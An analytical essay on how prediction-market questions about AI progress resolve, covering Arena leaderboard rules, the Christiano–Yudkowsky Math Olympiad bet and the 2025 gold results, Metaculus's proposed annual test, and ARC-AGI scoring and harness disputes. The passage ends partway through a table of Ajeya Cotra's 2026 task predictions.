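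Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a change in Arena's method altered a payout. Arena has changed how it ranks models, but this doesn't affect which model wins under Kalshi's terms. Those terms refer to "Rank (UB)", which ranked a model by counting only the models whose margins of error lay entirely above its own, and so allowed ties. Arena now gives every model a unique rank based on its score and shows ties in a separate "rank spread". The model with the highest score always had a Rank (UB) of 1, because no other model's margin could lie entirely above its own, and it would have won any tie on Kalshi's first tiebreaker, the Arena score.

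Changes to which votes count are a bigger threat. In May 2026 Arena began including votes from a new kind of comparison, added older votes of the same kind over the following month and warned that scores might shift slightly. In July it threw out all votes on Claude Fable 5 cast before 1 July, the day Anthropic brought the model back with new safety filters after a suspension. That change applied to four leaderboards but not to the text one. If it had applied to the text leaderboard and Fable 5 had been in a close race for first place, it could have decided who was paid. Kalshi's terms protect traders from revisions only if they are made after the check.

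Polymarket has adjusted its rules as the leaderboard site has changed. A market for 17 April 2026 ranked models by the "Score" column, according to Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, whereas the December rules start with "Rank". The rules also differ on what happens if the leaderboard disappears permanently. In June, Polymarket would have turned to another source, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*. Under the December rules, "Other" would win, so every bet on a named company would lose.

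### What the price can forecast

The winner of these markets is easy to forecast a few days before the check. On 24 November, when Google's models already held the top three places, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of winning the month. Forecasting several months ahead is harder because a single release can change the leader. On 14 August, Kalshi traders gave Anthropic a 66% chance of having the best model at the end of the year, with OpenAI second at 14.5%. Google's lead in November shows how quickly such a forecast can go out of date, although the traders weren't necessarily wrong, since a 66% favorite should lose about a third of the time.

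The price is much less informative about general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard on 11 September 2026, eight days after Greg Brockman suggested that it might be the first AGI. In mid-October no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February, was level with the newer and more expensive Fable 5. Voters may be unable to see the difference on the questions they ask. The model in first place was only 49 points ahead of the one in 30th, which means voters would have preferred it to that model 57% of the time.

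The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If every model improved enough to gain 200 points, the predicted votes and the winner would stay the same. Some company will have the top model every month whether AI is advancing rapidly or not at all, so a forecaster can't use the market's price to judge how close general ability is.

A question could measure progress by asking whether any new model will beat a named older one in, for example, 75% of votes, which is a lead of about 190 points. It would still measure popularity, and Arena would have to keep the old model in use until the deadline. That is far from certain, since Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models they tracked.

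## Exams set afresh each year: the Mathematical Olympiad and Metaculus's proposed annual test

A company can keep adjusting a model to suit Arena's voters because the voting never closes. It can't adjust a model to the questions on an exam first published after the model is finished. Those questions can't have contaminated the training data, and the developers can't have solved them beforehand and built in the answers. But developers who know the exam's subject can still prepare the model for that type of question.

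The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, provides such an exam every July. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. About 8% win gold. The problems always come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and developers can train on past papers going back to 1959. The protection that new problems offer is also short-lived because, as one Manifold trader points out, solutions appear online practically the next day.

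### A bet on gold by 2025

In November 2021 the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a near-term prediction on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the one they found, which was whether an AI would reach gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

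The AI had to exist before the contest it took and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for testing AI at the Olympiad. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make the system open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky rejected that condition as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could produce a NO even if the capability existed. He predicted instead that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. This looser wording later confused traders.

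Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this in advance as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

He was more confident about this prediction because gold depends on the mix of problems. A former medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest said that on the 2015 exam, a program built to work mechanically through geometry and equations might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving problem 6. Christiano later estimated that such skills would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such year in four is between 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) and 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

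Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their reputations, which Christiano measured in bits. If one forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened and the other gave q, the first gains log₂(p/q) bits on the second. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, if an AI won gold. Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, if none did.

Christiano also wrote down what a gold would mean for the broader question. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. To be consistent, he would then have had to lower it after a NO, but only to

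(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 0.24

He warned that the question had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. It mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

### Deciding what would count

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned the bet into a play-money market. It would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader objected that this favored YES, since only one of them had to acknowledge it. Requiring the loser to concede would have been stricter.

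In early 2025, traders argued over whether giving a new OpenAI model the 2024 exam could settle the market immediately. Some thought this was fair as long as the model hadn't seen the questions. Others replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second group in a comment on Manifold and said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

The year-end deadline raised a similar problem. A company might release a model in the autumn and claim that it had kept July's problems out of the training data, and Manifold traders doubted that anyone could check. Before the 2025 results came out, Christiano posted detailed rules:

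- Developers must have written the software, built the computer cluster and chosen the settings before 15 July 2025. They may not adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The system has 4.5 hours for each day's problems. It may draft many proofs in ordinary language but must choose one to submit for each problem.
- Only complete solutions count, with no partial credit.
- A company may grade its own answers if the grading looks defensible.

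He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, and would grow more suspicious after that.

Christiano also ruled out making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. A system with a 3% chance of gold on each attempt would have a 95% chance of at least one gold in a hundred independent attempts. The same kind of selection worried critics when Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Arena. But a hundred companies could make one attempt each, and a single success would be enough to resolve the question YES. That is reasonable for a question about whether any capable system exists, though it makes a YES weaker evidence about the system that succeeded.

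### The gold-level results of 2025

On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes his statement that the model had worked under contest rules, without tools or the internet. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its model Gemini. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

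Only Google had officially entered the Mathematical Olympiad, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the standards they apply to students. OpenAI had three former medalists grade each proof by its model and required them to agree.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO confirmed the answers were correct but did not validate the system or the process behind them. The public had to take both companies' word that they had kept to the time limit.

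*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that such details can matter enormously. He imagined a team leader who gives students extra days or hints, submits only the best of six answers, or withdraws the team if nobody does well. Students who might not reach bronze under normal conditions could reach gold under some of these. The essay counters that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of that help, so the objection mainly affects comparisons between AI systems. That seems right for the bet, which depended only on whether a system could reach gold.

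Manifold's price had been 82% in the spring but was only 45% just before the announcements, perhaps partly because publicly available models had done poorly on similar exams. It jumped to 93% after Wei's statement. The market then resolved YES, and Christiano, who had lost, confirmed the result. His other prediction was correct, since problem 6 was combinatorics and counted as the hardest under his procedure.

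Polymarket traders who bet on the same event fared differently. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows that 929 traders put about $1 million into a contract on whether "any AI" would get a gold medal by 31 December. The contract's listed sources were the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition for open-source systems. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's system was open source, and in the last trades NO cost 99.9 cents.

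| | Manifold, from the bet | Manifold, 2025 contest only | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Christiano or Yudkowsky | Reliable publications | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize |
| Deadline | System built before the contest | Report by 20 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Open source | Not required | Not required | Required in practice by the named sources |

Some traders had anticipated the difference. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one noted that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another suspected an open-source requirement. If both groups of traders agreed about the capability, and a YES ruling required it, the real-money price implied a 0.30/0.70, or 43%, chance of YES given the capability, which was too high. The obstacle Yudkowsky had refused to bet on in 2021 appears to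 have decided the Polymarket contract.

Metaculus' forecast date for "weakly general" AI stayed about two years away, while the forecast date for a gold got closer each year. In July 2021 the median forecast for gold was 2043. Over the next three Julys it was 2029, 2028 and 2026, so the remaining wait shrank from 22 years to seven, five and two. Better AI explains much of this, but forecasters also didn't have to wonder whether anyone would bother to test an AI, because the contest takes place every year whether or not an AI developer organizes a test, and a gold brings a company good publicity.

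The Olympiad can't register improvement indefinitely, though, because a system that gets all 42 points has no higher score to reach.

### What the gold said about general ability

Google's silver-medal score of 28 points in 2024 came from two specialized programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that the programs could process, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 Google's language model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Unlike programs such as AlphaProof, which can do little besides mathematics, a language model can also draft a contract or write software.

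The two companies differed in how much they prepared their models for the contest. Wei attributed OpenAI's result to general-purpose training methods and longer reasoning, and his colleague Jerry Tworek said OpenAI had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. Google gave its model extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions and some tips on approaching Olympiad problems. This preparation is legitimate, and human contestants do far more of it, but under Chollet's definition it makes the score weaker evidence of efficient learning. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence that its model was as general as the company claimed.

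None of this affected the market's resolution. Christiano's rules accepted formal proofs, and he had thought the most likely route to gold was a traditional theorem prover in a lucky year. The market would also have resolved YES if a faster AlphaProof had solved one more problem. A formal system from the company Harmonic did solve the same five problems. Anyone who raised their estimate of general ability because a language model had won gold was relying on the companies' descriptions of their systems, which the contract didn't require anyone to check.

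Even as a measure of mathematics, the 2025 exam was less informative than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. The exam therefore had no problems between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability would have been visible. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

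Epoch AI concludes that the real advance was in reliability. Each system had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, although no program could check such proofs automatically. This reliability may also matter in office work, much of which produces documents that only a skilled reader can judge, but the Olympiad tested only mathematics.

Mathematicians also doubted that the skill would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College recalled that, despite his own IMO gold, he had been in no position to help the research mathematicians at Cambridge. He called it an open question whether AI would progress from problems that need only high-school techniques to ones that need a deep understanding of modern research. The mathematician Daniel Litt noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes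 months or years. He thought AI would probably overcome many or all of the obstacles during his career, but a nine-hour exam could not test work that takes so long.

### Metaculus's plan to change the subjects too

In August 2022 Metaculus proposed an annual exam with new tasks from more than one field. It would test the most generally intelligent systems Metaculus could get, and developers wouldn't know the tasks in advance. *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* presents this as a way to assess Chollet's developer-aware generalization, which requires tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. A company that had trained its system on every past Olympiad might face different kinds of tasks, such as learning a board game or repairing a spreadsheet.

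Each event would also have forecasting questions that lasted only a year. Forecasters would soon learn how well they had done and could adjust before the next round, and on a real-money platform they would lose little interest on the money they had staked. Metaculus wanted the test to give a score for generality instead of a verdict of "general" or "not general", and to distinguish between even the weakly general systems of the time. The results might also show the "shape" of AI's abilities, meaning which skills were arriving early and which were lagging.

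The proposal's reading list included the measure by Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors, which rates a system as more general when it succeeds up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. On Chen's ratings, the 2025 gold systems fit that pattern perfectly, while AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 and failed one rated 35. But six problems from one subject are far too few for such a measure, and a problem's difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to its difficulty for machines. For example, in tests by MathArena, a group that gives models recent competition problems, no publicly available model solved the easiest problem of 2025, but one solved the problem rated 25.

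One commenter objected that a well-publicized test would speed up AI capabilities because developers would compete for higher scores. The commenter held this view only weakly, but said that several people connected with the research organization Rethink Priorities shared the worry. Metaculus replied that the concern was valid and that the event should not go ahead until the organizers had carefully considered the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, and consulted several disinterested people. It also offered a rough idea for an event designed to be beneficial overall.

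Later experience with the Olympiad gives the objection some support. Google thanked well over a hundred people in its announcement, and the companies plainly valued being first. But OpenAI reported little work aimed at the contest, and its researchers presumably would have improved the model's reasoning anyway. Developers would also have less to aim at in a test with unknown subjects, although they could prepare for it only by making systems more general, which is what the critics were worried about.

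Other commenters doubted that the test was practical. Many of the tasks that would settle questions about AGI are complicated and physical, such as driving past a road sign with unfamiliar wording. An organizer could grade each step of a task separately, so that a system with only some of the skills would still get a score. This would take a lot of work for the organizer and for the developers, who would have to connect their systems to each task. Metaculus doesn't address this problem in its published replies.

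Keeping the tasks secret was another difficulty, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them through the company's own servers, where the company could record them. A commenter suggested asking companies to agree not to. Changing the tasks every year makes a leak less harmful, since recorded tasks won't be used in the next test. A leak would do more harm to ARC, whose designers reuse hidden tasks.

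Metaculus appears never to have held its proposed annual test. It later built a recurring test of forecasting alone. Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* invited people to enter bots in contests starting in July 2024, with each entrant supplying the bot's code or a description of it. Since February 2026 these contests have been part of the FutureEval project, which includes a $1,000 tournament every two weeks. Metaculus advertises FutureEval as free of contamination because the bots predict events that haven't happened yet.

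These contests keep the most practical part of the 2022 plan. News events keep providing new questions whose answers nobody can leak, and the answers eventually become known at no cost. Metaculus did not have to invent varied tasks, but a developer can prepare for forecasting just as Google prepared for olympiad problems.

### Comparing one year with the next

A new exam may be easier or harder than the last one. A system that solves every problem rated 25 or below, and none rated higher, would have scored 35 points in 2025. The Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In a year when only the easy and medium problems were rated 25 or below, the same system would score 28. That seven-point gap equals the difference between Google's 2024 and 2025 scores. Google's systems did improve, as the shorter working time shows, but the scores alone are poor evidence of how much.

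The Olympiad partly corrects for this because hundreds of people take the same exam, and the medal thresholds move with their scores. A gold medal therefore means something similar from year to year, even if the difficulty of scoring 35 points changes. The correction works less well for machines, because an exam that is hard for people may suit a geometry program. A Manifold trader stayed out of the market partly because the organizers might choose problems that are especially hard for AI.

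Metaculus's proposed event would have made this harder by changing the subjects. If a system scored 60 on one year's puzzles and 50 on the next year's programming tasks, nobody could tell whether the system had got worse or the tasks had got harder. The organizers could have tested the previous year's systems, if the companies still offered them, on the new tasks and treated the difference between the old and new systems' scores as progress. They could also have reused some secret tasks each year to make scores comparable, but this would have exposed those tasks to the companies' servers more than once.

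The difficulty of the next exam matters even for a question that lasts only one year, because the question writer has to choose a threshold before anyone has seen the tasks. If the threshold were a fixed score, forecasters would have to guess how hard the organizers would make the test. It would be better to ask whether any system will beat the median score of a group of human volunteers on the same tasks. FutureEval already makes this kind of comparison by giving some of its questions to professional forecasters. If the test changed subjects every year, the organizers would have to recruit suitable volunteers each time and decide how much practice to allow them.

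## Tests built to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI

Each Olympiad has new problems, but developers know years ahead that the problems will be in mathematics. In ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, every task has its own rule, which the test-taker has to work out from a few examples or by trial and error. The aim is to measure how efficiently a system learns, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

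### From puzzles to games

A task in version 1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. The same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid. Version 2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines several steps or rules in one task. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

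Version 3 appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of language or culture wouldn't help. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and things that pursue goals.

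Of the games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models through the companies' servers. It reserves the remaining 55 for a prize competition. In the first two versions, the public and hidden tasks were very similar. In the third, the hidden games are harder and deliberately different, so practicing on the public ones should help less.

### What counts as human level

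Two people tested on version 1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For version 2, the foundation recruited more than 400 people and kept tasks that at least two of them had solved. It reports the group's score, 100%, as human performance. News reports put the average individual's score at 60%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online essay, argues for about 53%.

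The human figure for version 3 is also a group result. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Suppose that 30% of people can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two out of ten do so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.85

so the game would probably qualify. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a typical person would probably fail some of the others.

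The scoring rule for version 3 compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person needed. At launch, the score for each level was

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If that person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scored (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. An AI that took twice as many actions as the person scored 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight.

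A system could therefore score 50% by finishing every level with about 1.4 times as many actions as the human player, or by matching the human player on half the games and failing the rest completely.

By mid-April 2026 the foundation had relaxed the scoring rule. The human baseline became roughly the median number of actions among players who finished the level. The cap on a level's score also rose to 1.15, so a system can make up for a slow level with a quick one. Suppose the second-best player took 10 actions on a level, and the median player and an AI each took 14. The AI would have scored (10/14)², or 51%, under the March rule and 100% under the April one.

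### How fast the scores rose

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum essay, cited this as part of the evidence that AGI was not close. By December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 led the commercial models with 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%.

Scores rose faster on version 3. Every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, and the best verified score was still 1.5% at the end of June (Karten, 2026, *Continual Harness*). Within about two months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory, and 99.9% with another.

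ARC Prize tested that model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features of the developer's service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

The table's figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the standard-harness scores for the two newest models, which come from two November 2026 posts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

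| Model | Date in 2026 | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for Fable's 97.7%, but it evidently wasn't the standard one. The same list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, a comparison many news reports repeated. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6's score came from the standard harness and GPT-6's from the adapter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, still much higher than GPT-5.6.

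### Which harnesses to allow

Chollet argues that an AGI shouldn't need people to prepare instructions for each new task, because ordinary people can solve these games without any. At launch, the official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no added tools. The foundation worried that if a harness supplied strategies, the score would measure the intelligence of the engineer who wrote them.

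The foundation supported this with a test of a harness that researchers at Duke University had built by hand. On a version of one game, TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, and the foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also reports that the researchers developed their harnesses on three other games and had no access to the rest at the time, so TR87 was apparently new to them too. If so, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which is weaker evidence against harnesses than the foundation suggests.

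The rule was called into question in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with two settings turned on, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that summarized older material. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings like these if every customer can use them, the company didn't develop them for the test, and the settings and cost are clearly reported. He rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that different settings make it harder to compare companies.

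Some developers think the whole system should count. NVIDIA argues that a model is only one component of an agent, and reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with a general harness that programmers already use in their products. Nobody wrote that harness for these games, so Chollet's objection to custom-made ones hardly applies. However, outside developers can normally test only on the public games, which are easier, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30%. The foundation has even released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

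Much of the benefit of a good harness seems to come from memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. People remember how they solved earlier levels of a game, and letting a model keep its earlier reasoning gives it no information about the game beyond what it worked out itself. The adapter therefore seems to be the fairer test of learning, though the standard harness is better for comparing companies.

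### Three wordings of one question

Suppose that in spring 2026 three people wrote a question with the headline "Will AI solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" and chose different criteria.

| The question resolves YES if, by 31 December 2026, | Does GPT-6.2 Astra's November result meet the criteria? |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize reports a score of 100% for any model, with either harness | Yes, with the adapter |
| ARC Prize reports a score of 100% on the Standard harness | No, the model scored 70.3% |
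| ARC Prize awards its Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 | No, the winner must publish its code |

The first question resolves YES. The other two resolve NO unless another system meets their criteria by the deadline. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* rules, the Grand Prize goes to the first eligible agent to score 100%. OpenAI's model can't win because OpenAI hasn't made it open source. ARC Prize scheduled the announcement of this year's results for 4 December.

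The third wording is the hardest to satisfy, but a YES would be weaker evidence of general learning than a YES under the second, because competitors may build an agent specifically for these games and the strongest general models are ineligible. A real market on version 2, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, had a similar rule. It counted only the prize-winning entry's score, which was 24%, and resolved NO. Soon afterward, traders in another market cited a record of 54% for a system that used GPT-5.2.

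The threshold matters as much as the harness. If the first wording had required 99%, it would have resolved YES in September. If the second had required 75%, it would have resolved YES because of Claude Fable 5.2, although GPT-6.2 Astra had the headline score of 100%. Naming the leaderboard as the source would have caused another problem, because a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All of GPT-6 Astra's published runs on the semi-private games cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize reported the results anyway, but a trader who had bet on NO could have cited the note.

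Manifold's question *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* is close to the first wording. It resolves YES if the benchmark's creators find that a model has scored at or above the human baseline. On 1 May the price was 16%. One trader put the chance below 1%, while another had sold his NO position after the ARC Prize Foundation changed the baseline. In September, the foundation announced that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, but its overall score was 99.9%. A resolver who took the baseline to be a score of 100% would have had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra in November to resolve YES.

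### Questions that needed changes

Metaculus avoids setting a threshold by asking what the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 will be before 2027. A listing stored between July and October 2026 showed a median forecast of 96.5% from 755 forecasters, with half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. The leading scores in ARC Prize's list are consistent with a hidden set of 120 tasks, where 92.5% is 111 tasks and 95.8% is 115. Solving one more task would raise the record to 96.7%, just above the median forecast.

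With so few tasks left, the result may depend on flaws in the test. According to a Manifold trader, the organizers had updated 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks by spring 2025 after people found mistakes. Some tasks are also deliberately ambiguous. If a system stops at 96%, it may have failed the remaining tasks because it couldn't solve them or because the answer key was flawed.

Traders in a January 2025 Manifold market, *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, bet on whether the foundation could produce another test that was easy for humans and hard for AI. For the market to resolve YES, the foundation had to announce one by the end of the year, and the best AI score published in the next three months had to be less than half the "human-level target". The market's creator had to clarify how cost would be treated and what that target meant while people were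 trading.

A trader asked about cost because of a recent result on version 1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The trader asked whether an equally expensive run would count on the new test, and the creator decided to ignore cost limits. This clarification is dated "2025-09-01" on the market page, but a copy of the page from April 2025 already includes it, so the software probably swapped the day and month of 9 January.

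The human target became a problem when version 2 came out in March. The creator knew that at least two people had solved each task but couldn't find an average score, so he used the 60% that TechCrunch had reported. An AI now had to stay below 30% for the market to resolve YES. If he had used the group's score of 100%, the limit would have been 50%, and an AI score of 40% would have resolved the market YES instead of NO. The choice probably made no difference, because the top models scored under 5% at launch, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, and o3 got 3% in May. The market's price was 82% in April and 88% in a later copy.

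Even a clear YES would have shown only that the test stayed hard for three months. Version 3 would have met the same standard, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it about two months later.

Changes by the foundation or by market creators also affected other Manifold markets. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* switched to the more generous scoring rule in April 2026, because the data for calculating scores under the old one weren't public. Traders who had bet on a later date lost out because of the switch, not because they had misjudged AI. In Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the creator decided in February that general harnesses would count but ones built for ARC would not. One trader complained that this changed the question. Another thought the distinction slightly incoherent, because general coding tools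 also have several copies of a model work on parts of a task.

The foundation also changed the conditions for winning its Grand Prize. Under the 2025 rules, an open-source system had to score 85% on version 2's private tasks. For 2026, the foundation guaranteed that it would award the version 2 Grand Prize, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* made 85% the condition for a separate $150,000 bonus. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* resolves YES if the prize is awarded, even if the 85% requirement changes, so it could resolve YES without any eligible system coming close to 85%. Manifold's earlier *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* avoided this problem by keeping the 85% threshold even if the foundation changed its own.

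### Better learning or better practice

The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles helped models on the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of grid puzzles, check the answers with a program, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With enough of this practice, the model has less to learn when it attempts the hidden puzzles. The paper's evidence is that Gemini 3 called the number 3 "green" and the number 6 "magenta", as ARC does, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colors. This shows that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC material, but not that Google used the material to raise its score.

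The gap between versions is further evidence of this. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 but only 7.8% on version 3 with the standard harness. If learning ability had produced the version 2 score, the version 3 score would probably have been closer to it. The missing memory explains part of the gap, but even with OpenAI's settings the model scored only 38.3% on version 3.

Version 3 provides better evidence of real learning. Developers couldn't practice on the hidden games, and the designers made them unlike the public ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning. GPT-6 Astra planned its moves using a compact notation it invented for each game's objects and rules. It also needed about half as many actions per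 level as the median player.

Companies could still have trained their models on thousands of invented games with the same kind of screen and controls. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared this way, but outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Results on other tests also give some reason for doubt. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on an overall index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, improving at long office-style projects but getting worse at reasoning over long documents. This is only indirect evidence about learning, because such an index mostly measures existing skills.

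The models' efficiency also depends on whether one measures experience or money. GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of each game, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An employer who wants a machine that learns new jobs cheaply would care about both measures.

Targeted practice probably explains much of the rise in scores on version 2. It is a less convincing explanation for version 3, because a model has to discover the rules of each hidden game as it plays. But skill at learning small games with fixed rules may not carry over to learning a job. ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, partly because the real world is more complex and open-ended than these games.

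A forecasting question could better separate learning from practice by using existing models' scores on a new version as soon as it comes out. But the foundation designs its tests to be hard for current AI. Leading models started below 5% on version 2 and below 1% on version 3, although they had improved greatly in between. A low opening score on the next version would therefore mainly show that the designers had found another weakness. A more informative question would use new games from designers who had never tried their games on an AI, and would resolve on the first scores of models finished before the games existed.

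## Lists of tasks and definitions settled by a judge

ARC-AGI's games are all of one kind, so even a perfect score on them is little evidence that the same system could organize a wedding or write a good novel. A question writer can test a wider range of abilities by listing varied tasks and letting a judge decide which of them AI can do. The judge can accept evidence that the question writer didn't foresee, but anyone who bets on the outcome has to predict how the judge will decide as well as what AI will be able to do.

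### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published ten such tasks, in five pairs, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one, so she expected it to be able to do about five of the ten. For tasks that would be expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understand what current AI can do.

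Her review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the position on 13 August:

| | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Apparently met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
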